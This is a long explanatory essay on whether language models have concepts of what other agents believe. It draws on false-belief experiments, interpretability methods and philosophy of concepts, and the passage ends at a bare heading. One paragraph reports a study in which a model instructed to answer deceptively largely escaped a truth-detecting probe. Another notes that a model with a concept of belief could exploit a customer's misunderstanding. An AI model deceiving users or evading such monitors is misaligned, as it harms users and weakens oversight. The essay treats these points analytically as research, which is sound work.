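# Do language models have concepts of what other agents believe?

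## What is being asked when we ask whether a model has a concept of belief?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text how passages tend to continue. Its developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A capable model given the sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" answers "blue" when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is, and "red" when asked what colour it is. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used sentences of this kind to look for where inside a model the processing behind the two answers diverges.

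To have a concept of belief, the model must be able to represent Anna as someone who takes the world to be a certain way and may be mistaken. If we infer directly from the two right answers that it has this concept, we conflate three claims.

1. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes the sentence, carry information about what Anna believes.
2. The model uses that information when it answers.
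3. The state that carries the information is a concept, a reusable ability that combines with others to form whole thoughts. Someone with the concept of blue can think about blue cups, blue whales and a door that ought to have been blue.

Carrying information is an easy condition to meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the standard examples from philosophy: smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. A photograph of the sentence about Anna also carries information about her belief, but no one would say the photograph understands her. Because the word "blue" comes right after "Anna believes", almost any system that keeps a record of its input will contain numbers from which an observer could work out what Anna believes.

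A model could carry that information without using it. Suppose it answers questions about a person by repeating the first colour in the text, and questions about an object by repeating the last. It gets both answers about Anna's cup right when the belief comes before the reality, but both wrong when the order is reversed. In both cases, its activations may correctly record that blue goes with Anna, but this record has no effect on the answers. Steele and colleagues shuffled the order of the clauses in their test items to catch crude habits like this one.

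A model could also use information about what someone believes and still lack the concept of belief. For example, it might have an internal state that represents the colour Anna thinks a cup is, and changing that state from blue to green might change the model's answer from blue to green. But the state might affect the output only when the model is completing the sentence "Anna thinks the cup is". It might play no part when the model is asked whether Anna will be surprised when she opens the cupboard, or which cup she will bring if a guest asks for the red one. Philosophers disagree about what more a state needs to count as a concept, though most require that it can be recombined with other concepts to some degree and is somewhat independent of the current input.

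Vocabulary makes the confusion worse. In interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, "concept" often means any feature that a simple classifier can decode from the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard methods in those terms. In this sense, a model has a concept of belief if its activations contain decodable information about what an agent believes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) notes that engineers use "representation" just as loosely, for almost any activation pattern that correlates with something in the input. Philosophers and cognitive scientists require more than this, and part of the disagreement over whether models understand belief is about which standard a given experiment has met.

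### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Psychologists have worked on the human version of this question for almost fifty years. They use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, to others and to predict from them what others will do. This ability is awkward to test because people mostly believe what is true, so a child who ignores beliefs and goes by the facts will predict other people's behaviour correctly most of the time. To distinguish that child from one who does consider beliefs, a test needs cases in which somebody believes something false.

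Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, built such a case, which psychologists now call the false-belief task. A boy, Maxi, puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to the green cupboard. Children are asked where Maxi will look for his chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the blue cupboard, even though the chocolate is no longer there. None of the three-year-olds gave that answer consistently across two such stories, but 57 per cent of children aged four to six did, as did 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

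A wrong answer could mean that the child lost track of the story. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified the task and added checks for this. A doll, Sally, puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves it to her own box, and Sally returns. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble, where it really is, and where it was in the beginning. Of the 20 autistic children in the study, 16 failed the question about Sally but answered both control questions correctly. These 16 pointed to the marble's actual location every time, so neither forgetting nor guessing can explain their error.

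A companion task tests whether a child has just learned to name the original hiding place whatever happens. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True Belief Control Tasks Difficult?* describes a version in which Maxi stays and watches his mother move the chocolate, so the right answer is the green cupboard.

The sentence about Anna is a one-line false-belief task, but it states her belief outright. In Maxi's story nobody mentions a belief, and the child has to work it out from what Maxi did and did not see. Maxi's story also has a drawback as a test of language models. The story and its answers are all over the internet, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Large Language Models*, so a model may have seen them many times in training.

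Attributing a belief to someone is different from having one. A three-year-old who expects Maxi to go to the green cupboard has a true belief about the chocolate but, at least in this task, does not manage to attribute a different belief to Maxi. Conversely, a language model might represent that Anna takes the cup to be blue without itself believing anything about cups or about Anna. Whether any state of a model counts as a belief is a separate question with its own criteria, and Steele and colleagues decline to take a side on it. Belief attribution, as meant here, requires only that a system represent some agent as believing something, true or false.

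### What happens inside the model

The three claims concern internal states, so testing them requires some knowledge of how the models work. Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is whatever the network computes at a given layer and token.

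Each layer adds to a token's vector and leaves in place what was there. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that reaches layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the computation that the layer performs, then the vector that leaves it is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so what an early layer adds can still be there many layers later. At the last token of the text, the model converts the final state of the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

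Attention heads, components within each layer, are the only parts of the model that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose the text about Anna's cup is followed by the unfinished line "Anna thinks the cup is". The next word should be "blue", but the token "is" doesn't indicate a colour. If the model predicts "blue", attention heads must have moved the information behind that prediction from earlier in the text. A claim about where a model holds Anna's belief therefore names a layer and a token, and often a subspace, which is a small set of directions within the activations there.

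### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. To probe for Anna's belief, they would collect many sentences of the same type with different names, objects and colours, run them through the model, and save the activations at one layer and token. They would then train the classifier to predict the believed colour from those activations alone, and test it on new sentences. If it does much better than chance, the activations contain information about the believed colour. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes training a probe as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. However, a powerful probe can learn the task itself, or memorise which words go with which labels, and then its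 score reflects the probe's abilities more than the model's.

The deeper limitation is that a probe doesn't affect the model's answers. To find out whether the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether its answers change.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations, at a chosen strength, and observing how the output changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which is not about belief, reports that adding a single direction reliably changes the language a model writes in. Removing that direction did not erase the model's information about which language it was using. So a direction can be enough to change the output without being the only thing that carries the information.

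Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, is more like a transplant. The model processes "Anna believes the cup is blue" and, separately, the same sentence with "red". Researchers copy part of the activations from the red run into the blue run, at the moment of answering, and leave everything else alone. If the model now answers red, the answer depends on the part they copied. Van Duijn and colleagues give the usual score, where each $P$ is the probability of the answer "red":

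$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{blue run}}}{P_{\text{red run}} - P_{\text{blue run}}}.$$

Suppose "red" has a probability of 0.02 in the blue run, 0.92 in the red run and 0.74 after the transplant. The effect is then 0.8, meaning that the copied part accounts for 80% of the difference in probability between the two runs.

A probe can detect information in a model that has little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied an existing truth-detecting probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google. They had instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke its activations down into thousands of separate features and ranked them twice, by how closely they lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The tops of the two rankings shared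 only about 12 per cent of their features. Deleting features that ranked high on both flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6 per cent, against 1 per cent for features chosen at random. Much of what the probe picked up therefore had only a small effect on the model's answers.

A failed intervention should be interpreted as carefully as a successful probe. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered a fact perfectly from the activations, but gentle steering along the matching direction had no effect. In one of the models, the rate of truthful answers was already zero before steering, so the test could only have detected an increase, and the largest push in that series was less than a tenth of the typical size of the residual stream. The model may have contained the information without using it, or the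 push may have been too weak.

Probes provide evidence about whether a model has information about what an agent believes, and interventions provide evidence about whether it uses that information. There is no separate method for testing whether it has a concept of belief. Whether an internal state is a concept depends on the range of things it can do, and a single transplant at the end of one kind of sentence tests very little of that range. The evidence would have to come from many interventions on the same state, across questions and situations that have little in common except what somebody believes.

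### Why the answer matters

A few right answers are usually good evidence that a person understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions rule out most misunderstandings.

Wimmer and Perner found that children who could work out a protagonist's false belief could also use it to solve a problem they hadn't been prepared for. After the children predicted where the protagonist would search, the story continued, and the protagonist wanted either to tell a friend the truth or to deceive a rival. If Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard and wants to mislead his rival, he will send the rival to the green one, where the chocolate really is, and so tell the truth by accident. Children who had predicted the search correctly also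 got the questions about what the protagonist would say right 85 per cent of the time, at every age.

We can't assume the same of a language model, which may fail in quite different ways from a child. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever someone asks what a customer believes about a contract. If the state behind those answers serves only that form of question, the good score supports predictions about more questions of that form and little else. The model might still explain the contract as though the customer had understood it. A state that the model can use for any purpose would support much wider predictions. It could help the model notice and correct the customer's misunderstanding, but also exploit it, because deliberately deceiving someone requires representing the false belief one wants them to have, as Keller and Eisenmann point out.

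## What must an internal state do to count as a concept?

Philosophers disagree about both what concepts are and who has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three main options for what they are: mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects, which different people can grasp just as they can grasp the same number. A neural network can't contain an abstract object, but it could contain a representation or have an ability that plays the role concepts play in human thought. Several philosophers have tried to say what that role is.

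Most of them begin with recombination, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes part of the definition of a concept.

### The Generality Constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave this idea its best-known form in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Suppose someone can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad. According to Evans, the first thought requires an ability to think about John and an ability to think of someone as happy, and the second requires an ability to think about Harry and an ability to think of someone as sad. A person with these four abilities can also recombine them to think that John is sad or that Harry is happy.

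If the person couldn't do this, we would have no reason to divide the original thought into a part about John and a part about happiness. The thought might be a single reaction that occurs whenever John is happy and has nothing in common with any reaction to Harry.

Evans calls the general condition the Generality Constraint. If a subject "can be credited with the thought that a is ...", he "must have the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that a is G" for "every property of being G of which he has a conception". He must also be able to think that b is F, for every b he can think about. A person who can think about ten people and ten moods can therefore combine these twenty abilities to think a hundred different thoughts. A system without this structure would have to acquire each of those thoughts separately.

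Evans did not require combinations in which the property is of the wrong kind for the thing, and he treated full generality as an ideal that people's actual thinking only approaches. Others think even the ideal is too strong. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for Evans's version and argues for a weaker one.

Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can have this kind of structure. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks face a dilemma, which Martínez-Manrique sets out in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the only plausible explanation is that thought uses symbols that combine as words do, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. On their view, a network without such symbols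 can't explain the pattern, while a network with them is just another way of building a symbol system and adds nothing new to our understanding of the mind.

Tim van Gelder gave an influential reply in 1990. A written sentence contains the words it is made of. He suggested that a network might instead have reliable procedures for building a complex representation out of simpler ones and for recovering the simpler ones from it, even if the complex representation contains no copies of them. Martínez-Manrique was not persuaded that this or any other reply had met the challenge, but he was judging networks earlier than today's language models.

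He also points out that we can read Evans's condition in two ways. It may be a condition on how a thinker is built, which only symbol systems seem to meet, or a condition on when we may attribute beliefs to a thinker, which leaves room for other designs. Evans's talk of what a subject "can be credited with" fits the second reading, and so does his preference for describing thoughts as exercises of abilities instead of as arrangements of parts. On that reading, a language model meets the condition as long as it can form the recombined thoughts, even if its activations contain nothing that looks like a word for John next to a word for happy.

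### Is recombination enough?

Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, sets out two opposed views about what recombination is worth and then defends a position between them.

Minimalists think that cognitive abilities count as concepts if they recombine systematically. By this standard, many animals have concepts. Suppose a family's dog can expect the daughter to throw a ball and the father to fetch the lead. If it can also expect the father to throw the ball and the daughter to fetch the lead, its abilities recombine, and a minimalist will say that it has concepts of these people and their actions.

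The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued for something similar in bees. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the dance indicates the nectar's distance and direction. Carruthers describes another bee's response as a simple inference. The bee wants nectar, represents the nectar as 200 metres north of the hive, represents itself as at the hive, and flies 200 metres north. If the dance indicates a different distance or direction, the same inference leads to a different flight.

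Minimalists can deny that an abacus has the concept of seven because their definition includes the word "cognitive". The beads recombine perfectly, since any digit can occur in any column, but only the person reading the abacus uses the numbers. The abacus itself does nothing differently when its beads stand for 70 rather than 7. A dog that represents its ball as being under the sofa, by contrast, acts on that representation by going to the sofa. Minimalists can therefore require that a system use what it represents, without requiring language or consciousness. An activation in a language model fails this requirement if a probe can read it but it has no influence on the model's output.

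Intellectualists require much more of a concept. Some think that concepts require language. In *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, Temple (2017) traces this idea to Wilfrid Sellars, for whom having a concept means having mastered the use of a word, and finds it in three later philosophers who otherwise disagree sharply: Robert Brandom, John McDowell and Hubert Dreyfus. Other intellectualists think that concepts require thought about thought. They argue that to apply a concept, a thinker must be able to ask whether it applies, and so must be able to treat its own judgement as something that could be wrong. Donald Davidson concluded that nobody can have beliefs without having the concept of belief. If he was right, a system could not acquire concepts of cups and colours before it acquired a concept of what people believe about them.

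Camp agrees with the intellectualists that recombination is not enough for having concepts. A creature could meet the Generality Constraint in full but have each thought only when the matching situation is in front of it. When it sees John happy, it thinks that John is happy, and when it sees Harry sad, it thinks that Harry is sad. It could have any of the recombined thoughts if the matching situation arose. But it could never wonder whether Harry would be happier if John visited, or work out how to cheer him up, because both require thinking of a situation that doesn't exist yet.

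This creature lacks stimulus-independence, the ability to think about a state of affairs without directly encountering it. Camp argues that conceptual thought requires both recombination and stimulus-independence, and that the two together are enough. A thinker with both can engage with the world flexibly, abstractly and actively. Camp agrees with the intellectualists that the creature is not active, but she rejects their further claim that only language could supply what is missing. An animal that prepares a tool before reaching the place where it will need it is acting, without language, on a thought about something absent.

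Camp asks for less than Evans does. A thinker must be able to entertain many of the thoughts that its abilities could produce in combination, but not necessarily all. Having concepts is therefore partly a matter of degree. A bee flies to nectar it can't see, so it is not wholly tied to its surroundings. But a dance or an earlier visit prompts the flight, and the bee's representations serve few purposes beyond finding food and getting home. Many animals fall between the bee and a human adult. Martínez-Manrique draws on Camp to argue that there are two kinds of concept, which belong to different processing systems and recombine in different ways.

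Temple adopts most of Camp's account but objects that it can't explain what is distinctive about human rationality. He therefore treats concepts in Camp's sense as the middle stage of a development from simple representation to metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). This limitation in Camp's account is a problem if the aim is to explain why people can hold one another to standards of evidence. It matters less for deciding whether a language model's internal state is a concept, since a model might have concepts in Camp's sense and still fall well short of rationality in Temple's.

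### Many kinds of evidence, many uses

A dog or a bee can't tell us what it is thinking, so researchers who study animals need criteria they can apply to behaviour. Colin Allen and Marc Hauser proposed some in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991). An animal that can sort Xs from other things doesn't necessarily have a concept of X, because it may be reacting to a single sign that Xs usually give off. Allen and Hauser require that different kinds of perceptual evidence lead to the same internal representation, and that the representation contribute to a range of behaviours.

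Ants can sort dead nestmates from live ones without having a concept of death. They carry the dead out of the nest, but they respond mainly to oleic acid, a chemical that builds up in dead ants. When researchers put oleic acid on a live ant, other ants carry that ant out while it struggles. Here one kind of evidence leads to one kind of behaviour. An animal with a concept of death could recognise it from stillness, silence or a wound, and would then change its behaviour in several ways, for example by no longer waiting for the dead animal, feeding it or calling to it.

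In *The architecture of higher thought*, Weiskopf (2020) sets a similar requirement and calls it abstraction. Concepts let us group things that look different, such as a caterpillar and the butterfly it turns into, and separate things that look alike, such as jadeite and nephrite, two minerals with different compositions. Weiskopf counts one system as more abstract than another if it can represent categories the other can't, sort things differently, and represent some of the same categories in less detail.

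For a language model, wording plays the role of appearance. "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "Anna went out before Ben swapped the blue cup for a red one" both suggest that Anna thinks the cup is blue, but only the first mentions belief. A state that appeared only after verbs like "believes" would be a response to wording, much as ants respond to the smell of oleic acid when they remove dead nestmates, and will carry off a live ant coated in it.

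Weiskopf also explains why being able to tell two categories apart is not enough for having concepts of them. Very young infants can distinguish animals from vehicles in passive tasks, in which researchers measure how they react to what they see, but psychologists widely agree that this doesn't establish that the infants have the concepts. Weiskopf would also want an infant to be able to keep using the category for a while when nothing in view prompts it, and to combine it with other categories.

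### Who or what calls the representation up

In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), the American philosopher Jesse Prinz defines concepts partly by a thinker's ability to use them when nothing in view calls for them. Prinz is an empiricist about concepts, meaning he thinks they are all copies of perceptual representations or combinations of such copies. According to a critical notice of the book, also called *Furnishing the Mind* (2006), his theory holds that long-term memory contains large networks of perceptual information about categories such as dogs and fish. A concept is a small part of such a network that working memory can activate to stand for the whole category. Which part is activated depends on the context, so a diner and a scuba diver represent fish differently.

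On Prinz's theory, a concept of a dog is a copy of what we have in mind when we see one, so he needs a way to tell thinking about dogs from seeing them. He distinguishes the two by endogenous control, meaning that we can call up the concept ourselves with no dog around, whereas a dog in front of us triggers the perception. Prinz does not think this takes language, and he argues that some animals behave in sophisticated enough ways for us to credit them with concepts.

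Prinz's empiricism would count against a model trained only on text having concepts, because such a model has no perceptions to copy. But the critical notice gives a reason to doubt his empiricism. Physicists detect electrons with the help of a great deal of theory, so not every way of detecting something is perceptual. Endogenous control also doesn't depend on the rest of Prinz's theory. Weiskopf includes it in his own account even though he insists that people have concepts of things no sense could represent, such as the abstract mathematical spaces called Hilbert spaces.

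Weiskopf calls the wider property causal autonomy, and it comes in several strengths. In the weakest case, someone thinks about a pie that exists but is somewhere else. In a stronger one, someone thinks about a unicorn, which has never existed and so can't have caused the thought. Even when the thing is present, a thinker has some freedom, since a person looking at a cat can think about something else. This freedom doesn't have to be deliberate, since we don't choose what we think about when our minds wander. The most demanding form is directing one's own thinking, for example by deciding to think about quadratic equations instead of pie.

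In animals, stimulus-independence and endogenous control usually go together, but in a language model one can occur without the other. A model that processes a story about Anna never encounters her or her cup, so anything it represents about them, it represents in their absence. If that absence were enough for stimulus-independence, every language model that represents anything would have it. But a language model's stimulus is the text, and the words "Anna believes the cup is blue" may produce a representation of her belief as automatically as a red cup produces a perception of red in us.

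To keep Camp's condition from becoming trivial, we therefore have to apply it to the text too. The model should be able to represent what Anna believes when neither the story nor the question forces it to, and to keep or drop that representation depending on what it is doing. The representation can still have causes in the input, since a model's input and parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) determine its activations, apart from any randomness added during processing. Human thoughts have causes too. But the processing that serves the model's current task should be able to bring up the representation or set it aside, rather than particular words switching it on regardless of the task.

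### Shea's account: concepts as an interface

Nicholas Shea's account explains why endogenous control is useful as well as distinctive. In *Concepts as plug & play devices*, Shea (2022) observes that most research on concepts has studied categorisation, which starts with a stimulus, because it is easy to show people pictures and ask what is in them. But a lot of thinking starts with a thought, as when Darwin asked himself whether he should marry.

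Shea bases his model of such thinking on research into how rats navigate. The hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which is active when the rat is in a particular location. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring locations become linked, so activity in one tends to spread to the next. The brain can then temporarily disconnect the place cells from what the rat sees and does, run through several possible routes, pick the shortest, and reconnect the cells to guide the rat along it. Because the links formed during exploration can be used while the rat is still, it can plan a journey it has never made.

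Place cells in this example only represent locations. Shea argues that concepts can be taken offline in the same way, but that they also link general reasoning to special-purpose systems. A concept can combine with any other concept to form a whole thought and take part in general reasoning. It also gives access to systems that hold information in forms general reasoning can't use directly, such as maps, motor skills and habits of perception. In a series of experiments Shea describes, people had to predict when water would spill from a tilted glass. Those who reasoned about it usually got it wrong, but those who imagined tilting the glass could get it right, because thinking about the glass gave them access to information they already had.

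Margolis, in *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, illustrates the process with a person who wonders whether they can get a stuffed chair home from the shop on their own. The concepts in that thought set off a simulation of loading the chair into the back of the car. The chair doesn't fit in the simulation, so the person decides to ask a friend to lend them a minivan. To use a concept of belief in this way, someone who thinks that Maxi has a false belief about his chocolate would have to draw on what they know about how people search, what they say and when they get upset.

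Shea restricts the term "concept" to components of deliberate, conscious thought. If we applied this restriction, we would have to settle whether language models are conscious before asking whether they have concepts. But Shea presents the restriction as a stipulation that fixes his topic, and the planning he takes as his model happens in a part of the brain that is not thought to reason consciously. The idea of a representation with connections at both ends can be useful without the restriction.

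Margolis's main criticism is that Shea's book *Concepts at the Interface* says little about natural language, even though people often talk problems through, aloud or in their heads. He suggests that language might be what allows us to combine ideas from different special-purpose systems, or that it might only make combining them easier. People would be unlikely to put "colourless", "green" and "ideas" together without words, but the phrase takes no effort to say. Inner speech might also set off new simulations, which in turn prompt more inner speech.

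In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agrees that a full account would have to cover language. He says he tried to stay neutral between these possibilities because the evidence hasn't settled which is right. Against the strongest suggestion, he cites experiments in which people remembered sequences of positions around an octagon or noticed an odd sound in a series. People may do this with fairly general-purpose computations that don't involve language. Margolis himself mentions people with severe language impairments who can still solve arithmetic and logic problems.

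How much we should infer from a language model's fluency depends partly on whether language is what lets humans combine ideas freely. If it is, a system that has learned language very well may have acquired that ability too. If people combine ideas by some other means and only use language to express the result, a model could learn the patterns of the sentences without learning to combine anything. In both cases, on Shea's account, free combination is only half of what a concept needs. The language model would also need something for the combined thought to draw on, such as a working model of how people behave.

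### Five tests for a network

These accounts come from work on humans and other animals, but none of their conditions mentions brains or neurons. Weiskopf deliberately left the underlying machinery out of his account so that researchers could compare minds that are built differently. We can therefore turn the conditions into tests for a network. The table applies them to the example of Anna, who believes that a red cup is blue.

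| Test | What passing would look like | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the state. | Changing the state changes what the model says Anna thinks. | Minimalists and Camp; the others take it for granted |
| The state recombines across agents and contents. | The model can represent Ben as believing that the cup is blue, and Anna as believing that the door is locked, including in combinations it hasn't met before. | Evans, in full; Camp, to a large degree; Weiskopf and Shea |
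| Different kinds of evidence produce the state. | The state appears if the text says what Anna believes, if she missed the swap, or if she reaches for the red cup when someone asks for a blue one. | Allen and Hauser; Weiskopf |
| The state serves different tasks. | The model draws on it to predict which cup Anna will fetch, to explain her surprise, and to correct her mistake. | Allen and Hauser; Weiskopf; Shea |
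| The model can call the state up when the input doesn't require it. | The model takes Anna's belief into account while planning something else, though nothing in the text raises the subject. | Camp, Prinz, Weiskopf and Shea |

A single state, or at least a single reusable ability, must pass all the tests. Evans argued that someone who thinks John and Harry are both happy exercises the same ability twice. A model could answer every question about Anna correctly with one mechanism for sentences containing "believes", another for stories about people leaving rooms, and a third for questions about surprise. It would appear to pass the tests, but it would have three narrow skills where a person has one concept. To rule this out, researchers have to intervene on a single state and see whether all the answers change.

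A system may pass some of these tests and fail others. Weiskopf argues that abstraction, causal autonomy and free recombination are logically independent, that a system can in practice have some without the others, and that each comes in degrees. For example, a rat can use the place cells in its brain to plan without any input from its surroundings, but these cells don't combine freely with representations of other things. A language model might have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It might represent any character as believing almost anything, based on many kinds of evidence, but only when the text requires it.

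The authors would disagree about such a model. A minimalist would say it has the concept, provided it uses the state. Allen and Hauser would ask how many different tasks the state serves. Prinz would say it doesn't have the concept, and Camp would probably agree, since its representations would be active only when something prompted them, like those of the creature that thinks only about what is in front of it. Weiskopf could call it a marginal case. None of the five tests is specific to belief. A state that represented only where Anna last saw her cup could pass all of them, and it would then be a concept of something simpler than believing.

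## What would make it a concept of belief and not of something simpler?

A state that represents only where Anna last saw her cup will often match her belief about where it is, because people usually think things are where they last saw them. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, compare this with avoiding poison by smell. Someone who refuses foul-smelling food will avoid many toxins without knowing what a toxin is. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether belief has "something like an odour", something easier to represent that usually goes with it.

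Butterfill (2022), in *The Myth of Mindreading*, distinguishes tracking a thing from having a model of it. A process tracks a thing if how it unfolds depends on that thing, within limits and not by accident. A language model whose answers change whenever Anna's belief changes is tracking her belief. It might do so by representing her belief or something else that usually changes with it. These two possibilities predict the same answers in ordinary stories but different answers in unusual ones.

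### What a system might track instead

The crudest substitute for a concept of belief is a rule about behaviour, such as that people go back to where they put things. This rule correctly predicts that Maxi will look for his chocolate in the blue cupboard, where he left it, but it wrongly predicts the same when he has watched his mother move the chocolate to the green one. More rules could fix this, and Butterfill and Apperly concede that there is no limit in principle to what such rules could predict. A demon that knew everybody's past behaviour and every regularity in it could predict what people will do without any notion of a mind. A language model doesn't know that much, but it has been trained on far more stories about people looking for things than any child has heard.

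A system might instead keep a record of who has seen what. In an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, which Butterfill and Apperly discuss, a low-ranking chimpanzee watched someone hide food. It went for the food more often when a dominant rival's view had been blocked. A simple record that the rival had not seen the food would explain this. In another condition, the rival saw the food being hidden but not being moved afterwards. The low-ranking chimpanzees went for the food more often in this condition than when the rival had also watched the move. The rival had seen the food in both cases, so the simple record does not explain the difference. The low-ranking chimpanzees seem to have been sensitive to where the rival had seen the food.

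A third possibility is that the system stores an object's old and new locations, and attributes the old one to whoever was away when the object moved. *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989) illustrates how little understanding this takes with a child who thinks of the mind as a bucket into which copies of events fall. Maxi was there when the chocolate was put in the blue cupboard but away when it was moved, so his bucket holds only the first event. The child can pass the test by remembering who was present for which event, without any idea that minds interpret what they take in.

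This strategy fails when a belief was never true. *With Language in Mind* (de Villiers, 2021) gives the example of Lizzie, who absent-mindedly spreads hand cream on her toast, thinking it is butter. The jar never contained butter, so there is no outdated fact to attribute to her. Lies also create beliefs that were never true. Zaitchik-Samet told three-year-olds in advance that a character would lie about where an object was. Children who had only been told the true location could say what the person lied to would wrongly believe, but those who had seen the object there could not. A child who fails may therefore be able to attribute false beliefs but be swayed by what they have just seen.

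### Minimal theory of mind

Butterfill and Apperly combine these simpler ideas into a system that passes many false-belief tasks without representing beliefs. One reason to propose such a system is that adults sometimes track others' beliefs automatically. In one study, adults took longer to say where a ball was when an onlooker was wrong about its location, even though the onlooker was irrelevant to their task. But in other studies, thinking about beliefs took attention and working memory. Both findings would make sense if people have two ways of tracking beliefs, one of which takes little effort but is limited.

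The cheap version has four principles:

1. Bodily movements form units directed at goals. A goal is just an outcome the movements are for, so recognising one doesn't require attributing an intention.
2. An agent can act on an object only if she has encountered it. She encounters whatever is near enough, well enough lit and not hidden from her.
3. An agent *registers* an object at the place where she last encountered it, and nowhere else. To act on the object successfully, she must register it where it really is.
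4. An agent acts as if the object were where she registers it.

The third principle predicts that Maxi will fail to get his chocolate, and the fourth predicts that he will look in the blue cupboard. All four have exceptions, but they only need to work often enough to be useful. Butterfill and Apperly add that registration could cover properties other than location. A system with that extension could register Anna's cup as blue, so we can't use questions about its colour to tell whether a model represents what she believes or only what she registers.

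A registration can be incorrect and can cause action, as a belief can. But it is a relation between an agent, an object and a location, and such relations hold whatever we call the object. Suppose that Mitch registers Charly in Baltimore, and that Charly and Samantha are the same woman. Writing $R$ for registration, it follows that

$$R(\text{Mitch}, \text{Charly}, \text{Baltimore}) \;\Rightarrow\; R(\text{Mitch}, \text{Samantha}, \text{Baltimore}).$$

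The same inference fails for belief. If Mitch doesn't know that Charly is Samantha, he can believe that Charly is in Baltimore and keep looking for Samantha elsewhere. A system that represents only registrations can't explain his search. Butterfill and Apperly call this a signature limit, a pattern of failure that distinguishes minimal theory of mind from the full version.

One proposed test shows infants a puppet that looks like one person from the left and another from the right. An adult who has seen each side separately has reason to think there are two puppets, and so to reach for the second after the only puppet has left. An infant who represents the adult's belief should not be surprised by the reach. Low, Apperly and colleagues argue in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* that infants, children and adults share an efficient system, and that a flexible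 system, which represents beliefs proper, develops later.

Children find identity harder than this picture suggests. De Villiers describes a student, Esmé, who is growing mould on bread for a biochemistry project. Her roommate eats the bread. Esmé can truthfully say that her roommate ate her project, but not that her roommate *thought* she was eating it. Children still accept sentences like the second well after they pass the standard false-belief task. They may have been passing it with something less than a full concept of belief. Or they may have the concept and still need to learn that a belief is about an object under one description and not another, as a recent study concludes, according to de Villiers. A model's failure on identity is therefore some evidence that it tracks only registrations, but not conclusive evidence.

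### Representing a belief as something that can be wrong

The developmental psychologist Josef Perner argues that a concept of belief requires metarepresentation, or representing something as a representation. In the subtler form of his view, as Bloom and German (2000) summarise it, two- and three-year-olds already connect people with propositions, such as "the chocolate is in the cupboard", but do not appreciate that these can be true or false. They still have to learn that a belief represents the world and can misrepresent it.

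To have a concept of belief, a model must understand that a belief, unlike a registration, presents its object in a particular way. Sorting people's states into correct and incorrect isn't enough, since registrations can be incorrect too. Mitch's belief is about Samantha but presents her as Charly, and someone who understands this can see why it doesn't help him find Samantha.

Davidson held that only those with the concept of belief can have beliefs, so a believer must grasp that beliefs can be false. If I think there is a coin in my pocket, look, and find none, I may be surprised. For Davidson, this surprise involves recognising that what I believed differs from how things are. Perner, by contrast, allows that a child can have beliefs for years before it has the concept. Both agree that the concept includes the possibility of error, and for our question this agreement matters more than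 their disagreement.

Davidson also tied belief to reasoning. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) describe two of his requirements in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*: a person's beliefs must be logically consistent, and the person and their interpreter must agree about what counts as evidence for what. If Maxi finds chocolate smears on the handle of the green cupboard, we expect him to work out that the chocolate has moved. He has not encountered the chocolate again, so his registration is unchanged, but his belief has changed.

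Butterfill warns against expecting a sharper definition than this. He argues that researchers have no shared understanding of what mental states such as knowledge and intention are, and that they can't get one from everyday experience, philosophy or the existing tests. We can still ask which simpler alternatives a given result rules out.

### False photographs

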